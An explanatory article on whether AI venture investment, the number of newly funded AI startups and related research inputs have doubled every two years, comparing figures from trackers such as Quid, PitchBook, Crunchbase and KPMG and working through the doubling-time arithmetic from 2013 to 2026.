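# Venture capital, startups and researcher numbers in AI: how fast they have grown and whether they drive progress

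## What do venture funding, startups and researcher numbers have to do with AI progress?

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) needs money, people and compute, the computing power that researchers use to train, test and run AI models. A growing part of the money is venture capital, which specialised funds and companies invest in young private firms in exchange for shares. Investment in AI companies and the numbers of such companies and of people working on AI have all risen a great deal since 2010, but they have not necessarily grown exponentially or doubled every two years.

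How fast funding and researcher numbers grow matters for forecasting AI. A simple forecast takes the field's progress per calendar year and extends the trend. Jonah Sinick, who co-wrote a short survey of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, objected that calendar years are a poor unit. Funding, quality-adjusted researcher-years and computing power are more informative, because ten thousand people working on a problem for a year do more research than one thousand.

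### Inputs and outputs

Money, people and compute are inputs to AI research, while papers, patents and better models are outputs. A field can double its staff without doubling its discoveries, but inputs and outputs are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together and appear in the same charts of "AI growth".

Some outputs also measure progress more directly than others. A paper may contain nothing useful, so Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, reached in 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown name algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI, and add money as another way to look at these drivers, because money is what top decision-makers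 control.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, connect the two sides with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A is a catch-all term for productivity. The exponents come from US industry accounts, in which research organisations pay out about four fifths of the value they add as wages. With these exponents, doubling computing power with the same staff raises output by only about 15%. If computing power doubles every two years and staff numbers stay the same, output doubles every ten years, which is roughly the pace Douglas and Verstyuk found for papers and patents over the long run.

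The formula fits recent years less closely. Their index of performance on AI tests doubled every two and a half to three years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. They suspect that AI has taken a rising share of the world's computers, but their formula assumes a constant share.

Even simple counts of AI papers give doubling times ranging from two years to ten, depending on which papers are counted and in which decade. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, found more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers on a popular preprint server in 2018 as in 2009, a doubling in under two years. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) put the doubling time of monthly papers at about 23 months. Both counts cover only the boom years, and both rise when researchers who used to publish elsewhere start to post preprints.

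### How a startup pays for its research

A new company usually begins with a seed round, a small sum from wealthy individuals or specialist funds that pays for a first team and a prototype. If that goes well, the company sells more shares in later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. Each round sets a valuation, which is the price of one share times the number of shares. A "post-money" valuation includes the new cash.

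Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reached its Series H round by 2026. The round raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. The new investors therefore received a little under 7% of the company, and the rest was worth $900 billion on paper. They included sovereign wealth funds and large asset managers, so venture capital at this size is very different from a small fund backing a two-person startup with a prototype.

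Investors get their money back by selling their shares when a larger company buys the startup or when the startup goes public and its shares trade on a stock exchange. Many startups reach neither point, so the few large successes have to cover the losses on the failures. The University of Michigan's early $20 million investment in OpenAI grew to $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Going public also raises new money. When Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of its registration papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June, it had not set the number of shares or their price. It published its prospectus in October, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, describes the aim of the offering as raising capital for the AI build-out. Money from such a sale pays for the same chips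 and salaries as a Series H, but it does not count as venture capital.

A few large funding rounds can account for most of the venture capital invested in AI. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the value of AI venture investment in 2025, according to the OECD. So the amount invested can double while the number of funded companies barely changes.

From the bank account to a better model there are several steps. The company hires researchers and engineers and rents or buys compute. The researchers try out ideas in small training runs, most of which lead nowhere. What works goes into a large run, and that run produces the next model. If the model is good, customers pay for it and investors offer more money on better terms, which starts the cycle again. (That loop makes it hard to say whether funding causes progress or follows it.)

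Some of the money raised doesn't go to research. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told Wealth Professional that the Series H was for meeting customer demand, staying at the research frontier and bringing Claude to more workplaces, and only the second of these is research. Companies may also hold the money for some time before spending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as showing $141 billion raised to date and $131 billion still on hand, alongside compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Fundraising can therefore reach a record in a year when research does not, and commitments on that scale have to be funded mostly by future sales or further fundraising.

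A startup adds no research beyond what its staff and computers do. If ten researchers leave Google to found one, the number of AI startups rises by one, but the number of AI researchers stays the same. The new company may still matter, for instance because its founders pursue an idea that Google would have dropped, but that affects which research gets done more than how much.

### Who else pays

Large technology companies finance much of their AI research from their own profits. Dean describes how a small team at Google built a system in 2011 and 2012 to train neural networks across many machines at once. The networks were good at recognising speech, but they needed so much computation that, on one rough estimate, putting them into service would have meant doubling the number of computers in Google's data centres. Google designed its own chips instead, the Tensor Processing Units. None of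 that spending appears in any venture total. Such totals exclude companies' internal research budgets, their capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres), public funding, and every firm already on the stock market, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies*.

Governments also fund AI research, in smaller amounts. Hernandez and Brown cite a projection that the US Department of Defense would spend $4 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. Academic grants are smaller again. Sinick's survey estimated that the US National Science Foundation's programme closest to core AI received about $56 million in 2011, out of $636 million for all computer science. Universities still produced the largest share of peer-reviewed AI papers in every major country and region, according to the 2021 edition of Stanford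 University's yearly *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*. Paper counts somewhat overstate universities' share of research, because companies can keep results to themselves while university researchers have strong reasons to publish.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows by the same percentage each year takes a fixed time to double. Suppose it grows by a factor F over t years. Then its yearly growth rate g, in log points, and its doubling time T are

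g = ln F / t  and  T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling every two years means a yearly factor of √2, or 1.41. That is growth of 41% a year, or 0.35 log points. Ten years hold five such doublings, and 2 multiplied by itself five times is 32. A laboratory that started with 500 researchers would employ 16,000 a decade later.

| Growth per year | Log points | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
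|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| 20% | 0.18 | 3.8 years | 6.2-fold |
| 41% | 0.35 | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes estimates that the compute in frontier training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, while algorithms made each unit of compute 3 times as effective each year. Log points, unlike percentages, can be added, so the combined growth is 1.28 plus 1.10, or 2.38 log points a year. At that rate, effective compute doubles every three and a half months.

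Patents make a good worked example. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the AI Index, counts 3,833 AI patents in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023. That is a factor of 32 in thirteen years, so g is 0.27 and the doubling time is 2.6 years, or 31 months. This method uses only the first and last years, so an unusual year at either end distorts the result. The alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of every year's figures and use its slope as g. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, did this for patents and got a doubling time of 30.4 months. The two methods agree because patents grew steadily, but they can differ widely for a series with booms and slumps, such as funding.

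A fitted line also gives a doubling time even when growth isn't exponential. O'Neill and colleagues therefore discarded the series that fitted poorly, which left 158 of 298, and then chose twelve to present. This is reasonable for comparing exponential trends, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Where the two-year yardstick comes from

The figure of two years comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the number of components on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the line showed the number doubling every year, and Moore extended it to 65,000 components in 1975. His reasoning, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was that the cost per component fell as more components went onto one circuit.

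Ten years later the forecast had come true, and Moore predicted slower growth from then on. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which multiply to 640. The remaining factor of 100 or so came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years, and Moore suggested that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

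Moore got the slope right, though partly by luck. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, explains that his reasoning relied on a new type of memory chip that failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown arrived almost at once. Mollick argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws, and that it looks so accurate because the industry revised it whenever circumstances changed. Chip makers also planned their products around the forecast, which helped make it come true.

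AI researchers had good reason to adopt the doubling time as a measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled every 17 to 29 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months after that. Chips have stayed near the old pace, and Stanford HAI reports that the performance of machine-learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years.

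Venture funding and researcher numbers have no equivalent to the shrinking circuits on a chip, and even the chip industry needed more and more researchers to sustain its steady doubling. Doubling every two years is a yardstick here rather than an established finding, and nobody prominent seems to have claimed it as a general rule for AI funding or the number of AI researchers.

Two sources come close. O'Neill and colleagues compare private AI investment with Moore's law and find that it grows slightly more slowly, doubling every 27 months, but none of their twelve data series counts researchers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, "Biological Anchors", assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, but this is an assumption about the future and covers only one developer's spending on one model. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective judges that Cotra was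 fairly close on spending but put human-level AI much too late, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year and the forecast assumed 30%.

The best-known growth trend for researcher numbers is far slower. Sinick's survey cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1961 that the number of scientists in all fields had doubled about every 15 years for roughly three centuries. Price did not expect even this rate to last, and worried that the slowdown had already begun.

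## Has investment in AI companies doubled every two years?

Investment in AI companies doubled about every 2.3 years from 2013 to 2025, according to the AI Index. It grew 25-fold from 2013 to 2021, fell by 44% by 2023 and then almost tripled by 2025. Measured from 2021, the doubling time is nearly six years. Figures for 2025 range from about $210 billion to $582 billion, depending on what the tracker includes.

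### How the trackers count

Most figures on AI investment come from a few data companies, which collect press releases, regulatory filings and news of deals, label each company by industry and add up the amounts. The AI Index gets its numbers from one of them, Quid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two totals for 2025 that measure different things.

The larger total, $581.7 billion, is what the AI Index calls corporate investment, which includes private investment, minority stakes, mergers and acquisitions, and public offerings. Private investment, meaning venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, came to $344.7 billion. Mergers and acquisitions added $214.4 billion, and minority stakes and public offerings together made up the remaining $23 billion or so.

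Acquisitions make the larger total a poor guide to research budgets, because the payment goes to the shareholders who sell, and the lab may have no more to spend than before. SpaceX merged with the AI company xAI early in 2026 in a deal worth $250 billion, and then announced that it would buy Cursor, a coding startup, for $60 billion in shares. If Quid counts both deals in 2026, they will add $310 billion to that year's corporate investment, more than the total for 2024.

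The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) is published by PitchBook, a data company, and the NVCA, the trade association of American venture capitalists. It counts such purchases as exits, which let early investors cash out, and not as funding. Its funding total covers only companies headquartered in the United States. The total includes shares bought by individuals, venture funds and large corporations, but excludes deals made up only of loans. By this count, American AI companies raised $209.0 billion in 2025.

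Crunchbase, which runs a database of startups and their funding rounds, put AI venture funding at about $211 billion for the same year. That figure covers the whole world, so its similarity to the previous figure doesn't confirm either one. PitchBook's worldwide figure is higher. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that PitchBook counted $512 billion of venture deals in all industries in 2025 and that AI made up more than half, so at least $256 billion.

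Estimates differ even for a single country. Quid puts private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at $285.9 billion, over a third more than PitchBook and NVCA do. Some of the gap is probably because Quid includes private equity. Quid and PitchBook also keep separate lists of which firms count as AI.

Two other well-known sources add less independent evidence than they seem to. The accounting and consulting network KPMG publishes global venture totals every quarter, but its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) uses PitchBook's data. Our World in Data republishes a series that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University builds from Crunchbase's records. Agreement between KPMG and PitchBook, or between CSET and Crunchbase, would therefore not be independent confirmation.

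### What makes a company an "AI company"

The total for AI investment depends more on which companies are labelled as AI than on any other choice. PitchBook can give a company several labels, and in its list of the most valuable American startups it labels Stripe (payments), Ramp (finance software) and Polymarket (a prediction market) as AI and machine learning companies, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. A large funding round for Stripe would therefore raise the AI total, even though most of Stripe's business is payments.

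Quid's list is also broad. Of the $344.7 billion of private investment in 2025, $143.2 billion, or about 42%, went to the category that contains AI models, infrastructure, research and governance. Data management received $31.6 billion, the internet of things $14.6 billion and medical companies $11.8 billion. Much of the money outside the first category went to companies that apply AI to something else.

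Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) uses a narrower definition of AI and puts it at just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025, up from 7% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The 2025 share is half of PitchBook's or less. Multiplying Bain's shares by KPMG's worldwide totals for those years implies that AI funding grew about fivefold in two years, while Quid's private investment figure a little more than tripled. Broad definitions include many older software companies, whose funding grows more slowly.

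Measured AI investment can also grow because more companies call themselves AI companies, even if what they do hasn't changed. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) lists wide use of the AI label among the boom's effects on other startups. If a software company adds a chatbot and calls itself an AI company, its next funding round is counted as AI investment. None of the trackers corrects for this, so some of the growth in AI funding is probably due to relabelling, though the amount is unknown.

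### Announced sums, revisions and gaps

Trackers generally record a round when the company announces it, but investors may pay later or may have promised the money earlier. PitchBook and NVCA note that investors in many of the largest rounds pay in instalments or include sums they had already committed. Anthropic's $65 billion Series H included $15 billion from earlier commitments. The announced total was therefore 30% higher than the new money, and anyone who had counted the $15 billion when investors promised it would count it twice.

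Totals based on participation can also overstate how much large companies invested. KPMG's figure for corporate venture capital, $149.1 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, is the full value of every round that at least one corporate investor joined. If a chip maker puts $100 million into a $10 billion round, the whole $10 billion counts.

Figures also change after publication as late reports of deals come in. The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reported Crunchbase's first estimate that AI companies took 46% of global venture funding in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the figures Crunchbase used for that quarter as a comparison implied a share of 50%. Revisions of this size can easily change conclusions about a single quarter, but they hardly affect a doubling time measured over ten years.

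These totals exclude what large technology companies spend on their own research and data centres. Quid also omits government funds, which matters mostly for China.

Press reports often drop these distinctions. In July 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) gave a total $50 billion below KPMG's for the same six months. SiliconANGLE's article on 2025 called 2022 the record year for global venture capital, but in the PitchBook data that KPMG uses, the record was 2021, with $751 billion against $529 billion in 2022. AI's share of venture funding is 64% in one article and 83% in another because the first is Crunchbase's figure for the world in the third quarter of 2026, and the second is PitchBook's for the United States in the first nine months. A growth rate calculated from one tracker's figure to another's is meaningless.

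### Working out the doubling time

The table gives three series in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The first two are Quid data from the AI Index, and the third is from PitchBook and NVCA.

| Year | Corporate AI investment, world | Private AI investment, world | AI venture capital, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | – | – |
| 2015 | 25.4 | – | – |
| 2016 | 33.8 | – | 12.3 |
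| 2017 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 43.1 | 29.9 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 | 38.3 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | 49.8 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 121.2 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 84.1 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 70.6 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 115.8 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 209.0 |

Corporate investment grew about 40-fold from 2013 to 2025. Dividing the natural logarithm of 40 (3.69) by twelve years gives an average growth rate of 0.307 log points a year, or 36%. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.307, or 2.3 years.

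That is close to doubling every two years, but small differences in doubling time compound. If investment had doubled every two years from $14.6 billion in 2013, it would have reached about $930 billion in 2025, about 60% more than the actual total.

The choice of years changes the answer a great deal:

- From 2013 to 2021 investment grew 25-fold, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.
- From 2021 to 2024 it fell by 30%, so there is no doubling time at all.
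- From 2021 to 2025 it grew by 61%, which is a doubling every 5.8 years.
- From 2023 to 2025 it grew 2.9-fold, which is a doubling every 1.3 years.

Correct figures can make AI investment appear to be growing very rapidly if the comparison starts in 2023, or to have slowed if it starts in 2021.

Looking at every two-year period in the series avoids picking the years. Investment at least doubled in five of the eleven periods from 2013–2015 to 2023–2025. It came close in 2017–2019, growing 92%, but did not grow from 2022 to 2024. Private investment at least doubled in three of seven periods, and American AI venture capital in four of eight. "Doubled every two years" is therefore a rough long-run average, but as a prediction for any given two years it has been wrong about half the time.

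Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all thirteen values also gives 2.3 years. The fit suggests a less dramatic reading of 2025, when corporate investment rose by 130%. The line passes through $576 billion in that year, almost exactly the actual figure. In 2021 investment was about twice as high as the line, and in 2024 it was about 40% below. So the jump in 2025 looks like a return to the earlier trend as much as the start of a faster one. (The 2025 figure itself helps to determine the line, so the match is slightly flattering.)

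### What fell in 2022 and 2023

The corporate investment figures overstate the slump's effect on AI developers. Corporate investment fell by $160 billion between 2021 and 2023, but $93 billion of that was a fall in mergers and acquisitions, from $175 billion to $82 billion. Companies were buying fewer AI firms, at lower prices or both, which took no money out of the firms' accounts. Private investment, the part that pays for staff and computers, fell by 28%, and by 2024 it was slightly above its 2021 level.

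Deals other than private investment also contributed to the boom before the slump. Corporate investment more than doubled in 2020, while private investment rose by only 27%. Minority stakes and public offerings made up roughly half of that year's total, but only about 4% in 2025.

The slump extended beyond AI. According to KPMG, worldwide venture capital investment in all industries fell from $751 billion in 2021 to $362 billion in 2023, a drop of 52%. In the United States, AI funding fell by 42% over the same two years, while funding for everything else fell by 60%. PitchBook and NVCA attribute the high valuations of 2021 to low interest rates and plentiful money, which lifted startups of every kind. That year is therefore a bad baseline for measuring interest in AI, because the whole market was unusually high.

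### Private investment and inflation

The three series have different definitions, cover different regions and start in different years, but their doubling times are fairly similar. The next table shows the doubling times in years.

| Series | First year to 2021 | 2021 to 2025 | First year to 2025 | First year to 2025, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate, world (from 2013) | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
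| Private, world (from 2017) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| AI venture capital, US (from 2016) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Private investment is arguably the best measure of what AI companies can spend, and over the full period its growth comes closest to doubling every two years. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 27 months for the same category. Private investment also held up better after 2021 than total corporate investment because it excludes acquisitions, which fell.

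Adjusting for inflation modestly lengthens the doubling time. US consumer prices rose by about 38% between 2013 and 2025, or 0.027 log points a year. Subtracting this from the growth of corporate investment leaves 0.280 log points a year, a doubling time of 2.5 years. The adjustment matters more from 2021 to 2025, when investment grew more slowly and prices rose faster, and it lengthens the doubling time for that period from 5.8 years to about nine.

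Consumer prices only roughly track the prices AI companies pay, however. A dollar bought far more computation in 2025 than in 2013, and probably less of a leading researcher's time. Adjusting for consumer prices therefore understates the growth in what a company can buy if it spends mostly on chips, and may overstate it if it spends mostly on people.

### The record year of 2026

Companies in all industries raised $731 billion in venture funding worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, almost twice the $377 billion raised in the same months of 2025. According to KPMG, they raised $332.9 billion in the first quarter and $227.4 billion in the second. KPMG (2026) reported $170.9 billion for the third. The nine-month total is by far the highest for the first three quarters of any year, though about $20 billion less than the total for the whole of 2021.

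Venture investment in the United States has already broken its annual record in 2026. NVCA (2026) reports $515.8 billion through September, 44% more than in all of 2021, and attributes 82.7% of it to AI companies. AI companies therefore raised about $427 billion in nine months, compared with $209 billion in all of 2025.

This brings the American doubling time since 2016 to just under two years. Doubling every two years from $12.3 billion in 2016 would bring AI venture capital to $394 billion in 2026, and the actual total passed that level at least three months before the end of the year. Whether American AI funding has doubled every two years has depended on the end date used. Measured from 2016, the doubling time was 1.5 years at the end of 2021, 2.8 at the end of 2023 and 2.2 at the end of 2025.

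Venture funding was highest at the start of the year. Global funding was 49% lower in the third quarter than in the first, according to KPMG. US funding fell by 63%, from $267.2 billion to $98.4 billion. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) quotes the first-quarter figure from PitchBook and NVCA. International Business Times reports that Crunchbase also found a decline, with global venture funding down 25% from the second quarter to $159 billion in the third, of which $102 billion went to AI.

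Although the total fell by half within six months, the third quarter was still higher than any quarter between the spring of 2022 and the end of 2025. A small number of deals made the first quarter so high.

### How much depends on the largest rounds

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than all the world's startups together had raised in most quarters since mid-2022. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) also lists $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI in the same three months, and Anthropic raised its $65 billion Series H in the second quarter. The three labs' four rounds total $237 billion, about a third of the world's venture capital in the first nine months of 2026 and 46% of America's.

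Funding outside the very largest deals rose by about a fifth between the first and third quarters of 2026, while total funding fell by about half. KPMG attributes $188.6 billion of the first-quarter total to five American companies, which leaves $144 billion for all others. In the second quarter, three companies raised more than $5 billion each: Anthropic, the AI startup Project Prometheus ($12 billion) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek ($7.4 billion). Without them, the total is $143 billion. In the third quarter, the largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, according to International Business Times. None exceeded $5 billion, so nothing is subtracted from that quarter's $171 billion. The comparison is approximate because it combines KPMG's totals with Crunchbase's list of the largest third-quarter rounds.

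Large rounds also became more common in 2025, but there the growth was much broader. The AI Index counts deals by size:

| Size of AI private investment deal | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 | +87% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 | +96% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 | +89% |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 | +51% |
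| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 | +55% |

The number of billion-dollar deals nearly doubled, but so did the number of deals between $50 million and $500 million. Private investment rose 2.3-fold in 2025 because there were 56% more deals of known size and the average deal was 46% larger. Even without OpenAI's $40 billion round, the largest that the AI Index mentions for the year, private investment would have been twice as high as in 2024. (The number of newly funded AI companies also rose, by 71%.)

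Almost all the growth in 2026 came from larger deals. American AI companies closed 3,258 deals in the first half of the year, slightly fewer than half of the 6,827 in 2025. The average deal was $7 million in 2016, $31 million in 2025 and $109 million in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, Crunchbase counted 14 companies that raised rounds of at least $1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 16 in the second and a record 27 in the third. Those 27 companies raised around a third of all funding that quarter.

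By a rough estimate, American AI companies outside the three labs raised at least a quarter more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is strong growth by ordinary standards, though far below the headline rate. Excluding the three labs' four large rounds from the $427 billion raised in those nine months leaves about $190 billion. For 2025, excluding rounds of $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic and $5.3 billion for xAI leaves at most $151 billion.

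Investment in smaller rounds has hardly grown. PitchBook and NVCA report that rounds below $100 million made up 43.8% of American venture capital in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Multiplying these shares by the total for each period gives $94 billion, $106 billion and, for the half-year, $51 billion. Investment in these rounds therefore grew by about 12% in 2025 and then levelled off, while the annual pace of all venture investment more than doubled in the first half of 2026. At 12% a year, investment in smaller rounds would take about six years to double.

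That comparison is weak evidence about AI for two reasons. First, the figures cover all industries, and funding for American startups outside AI has shrunk since 2021, so that decline could hide growth in smaller AI rounds. Second, as round sizes rise, a fixed limit of $100 million excludes more ordinary companies every year. In KPMG's worldwide data for 2026, the median round at Series D or later is $121.7 million, so a typical late-stage round now counts as a megadeal.

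### Growth from a larger share

AI funding in the United States grew 17-fold between 2016 and 2025, both because investors put more venture capital into startups overall and because a larger share of it went to AI. Venture capital in all industries grew 3.8-fold, from $83.7 billion to $319.2 billion, while AI's share rose 4.5-fold, from 15% to 65%. On a log scale, the rising share accounts for slightly more than half of the increase in AI funding.

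That source of growth has nearly run out. The share is already 82.7%, so a rise to 100% would add only another 21% to AI funding. After that, American AI venture capital could grow no faster than American venture capital as a whole, which doubled every 4.7 years from 2016 to 2025. The total grew much faster in 2026, but mostly because of the same few AI rounds. For AI funding to keep doubling every two years, total venture capital would have to grow about twice as fast as it did before 2026, or the labs would have to raise money from sources that venture trackers do not count, such as the stock market.

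## Has the number of AI startups doubled every two years?

The number of newly funded AI companies doubled about every 4.3 years from 2013 to 2025, roughly half as fast as investment in AI. It rose 71% in 2025, but since 2013 it has never doubled within two years. In 2026 the money invested in AI almost tripled, while the number of deals stayed level or fell. Few of these companies do research that advances the field, so their number is a poor measure of research.

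### Founded, funded and deals

Someone who quotes the number of AI startups may mean companies founded, companies newly funded or funding deals.

Nobody seems to publish a reliable worldwide count of AI companies founded each year. Databases usually add a startup when it raises money, so they can miss those that never do. Despite its title, Our World in Data's *Newly founded AI companies* (2026) counts newly funded companies.

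The best-known count of newly funded AI companies comes from the AI Index. Its data supplier, Quid, searches company descriptions and websites for AI keywords and keeps the companies that raised more than $1.5 million, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026). Companies that relabel themselves as AI can therefore inflate this count too. The threshold has stayed at $1.5 million while inflation has cut its real value by more than a quarter since 2013, so smaller startups now qualify. Both effects make growth look faster than it is. On the other hand, AI coding tools have made it cheaper to build a product, and the count leaves out startups that raise less than $1.5 million.

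The count also lags behind company formation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) found that the AI startups in their sample received their first funding about ten months after founding, on average, so many of the companies in the 2025 figure were probably founded in 2024 or earlier.

Deal counts measure activity more than the number of companies, because one company can raise money twice in a year. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) notes that the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies, which raises the number of deals even if no new companies appear. Counts for recent periods also rise as late reports come in.

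None of these counts subtracts companies that close, which doesn't affect yearly figures but inflates any total of "AI startups in existence". Adding up the AI Index's yearly figures gives about 18,100 companies since 2013, including those that have since failed or been sold. This running total doubled from 2015 to 2017, mostly because the count started only in 2013, and its latest doubling took four years.

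### The AI Index series

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces the series up to 2024 from the 2025 edition of the AI Index. The figure for 2025 comes from the 2026 edition.

| Year | Newly funded AI companies, world | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 495 | – |
| 2014 | 568 | – |
| 2015 | 572 | +16% |
| 2016 | 712 | +25% |
| 2017 | 983 | +72% |
| 2018 | 1,234 | +73% |
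| 2019 | 1,198 | +22% |
| 2020 | 1,406 | +14% |
| 2021 | 1,876 | +57% |
| 2022 | 1,601 | +14% |
| 2023 | 1,891 | +1% |
| 2024 | 2,049 | +28% |
| 2025 | 3,499 | +85% |

The number of newly funded AI companies grew 7.1-fold from 2013 to 2025, doubling every 4.3 years on average. The doubling time is 5.4 years if the series stops in 2024, and 4.7 years if a straight line is fitted to the logarithms of all thirteen values. Doubling every two years from 495 would have produced about 31,700 newly funded companies in 2025, nine times the actual number.

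The number of newly funded companies has not doubled in any two-year period since 2013, although investment at least doubled in about half of those periods. The number of companies came closest to doubling from 2023 to 2025. From 2021 to 2024, it grew by only 9% in total.

Joining two editions is safe only if Quid did not revise the earlier years in between, and it seems not to have revised the overall figure for 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the number of companies grew 70.8% to 3,499 in 2025, which implies 2,049 in 2024, the same as in the previous edition. The US figure for 2024 changed by about 2%, which hardly matters here. It was 1,073 newly funded companies in the 2025 edition, while the reported growth of 77.8% to 1,953 in 2025 implies about 1,098.

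The number of newly funded generative AI companies (those whose systems produce text, images or code) did more than double every two years. Quid counted 21 in 2019 and 311 in 2025, a doubling every year and a half. That growth started from a small base, and it slowed to 45% in 2025.

### How much of the 2025 jump is real

The 71% rise in 2025 probably overstates the growth in the number of AI startups, because other counts grew much less. Late entries can't explain the 71% rise, since the 2024 figure was the same in both editions.

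CB Insights, another data company, counted 8,170 AI deals worldwide in 2025, up 10% from 7,439 in 2024, according to the quarterly figures in its *State of Venture* (2026). Quid's number of deals rose by 56%. Larger rounds may explain part of the gap. The median AI deal in CB Insights' data rose from $3 million to $4 million in 2025, so more startups would probably have cleared Quid's threshold even if the number raising money had hardly changed.

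Relabelling may also have contributed. Only 97 of the 1,450 additional companies in 2025 were generative AI companies by Quid's definition, which is odd given that generative AI set off the boom. The definition may be narrow, so that a startup selling legal software built on another company's language model counts as legal technology. Many of these firms may instead be relabelled software companies. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

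The total number of new startups has grown slowly. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (2025) counts American companies in all industries that raised their first venture round. There were 3,939 in 2015 and 4,679 in 2024, and projecting from the first nine months of 2025 gives about 5,540 for that year. At the average growth rate from 2015 to 2025, the number would double in about twenty years. Most of the growth in newly funded AI companies has therefore come from AI's rising share of new startups, much as its rising share of venture capital raised the amount invested.

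### Deals fell in 2026, or seemed to

CB Insights counted 1,965 AI deals in the first quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than a year earlier, although the money invested was more than five times as high. Its later figures show a steeper fall. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on CB Insights data, gives about 8,200 AI deals for the first nine months of 2026, down 21.4%, while the amount invested rose 2.8-fold. (These figures include many more deals per quarter than the earlier ones, so CB Insights must have changed its coverage or its definition of AI.)

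Late reporting could account for much of this fall. In April, CB Insights counted 6,599 deals across all industries in the first quarter. The figures in Kommersant imply about 8,600 for the same quarter, 30% more. If the third-quarter count of 6,900 also grows by 30%, it will reach about 9,000. That would almost exactly match the third quarter of 2025 and eliminate the reported drop of 23%.

Something similar happened a year earlier. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024's Record Total of $108B* repeated CB Insights' initial finding that AI deals had fallen by 22% in the third quarter of 2025. By April 2026, CB Insights had revised the fall to 5%. Reports that deals have hit a record low, such as the one law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) based on CB Insights' second-quarter data, deserve some scepticism because those figures may also be revised.

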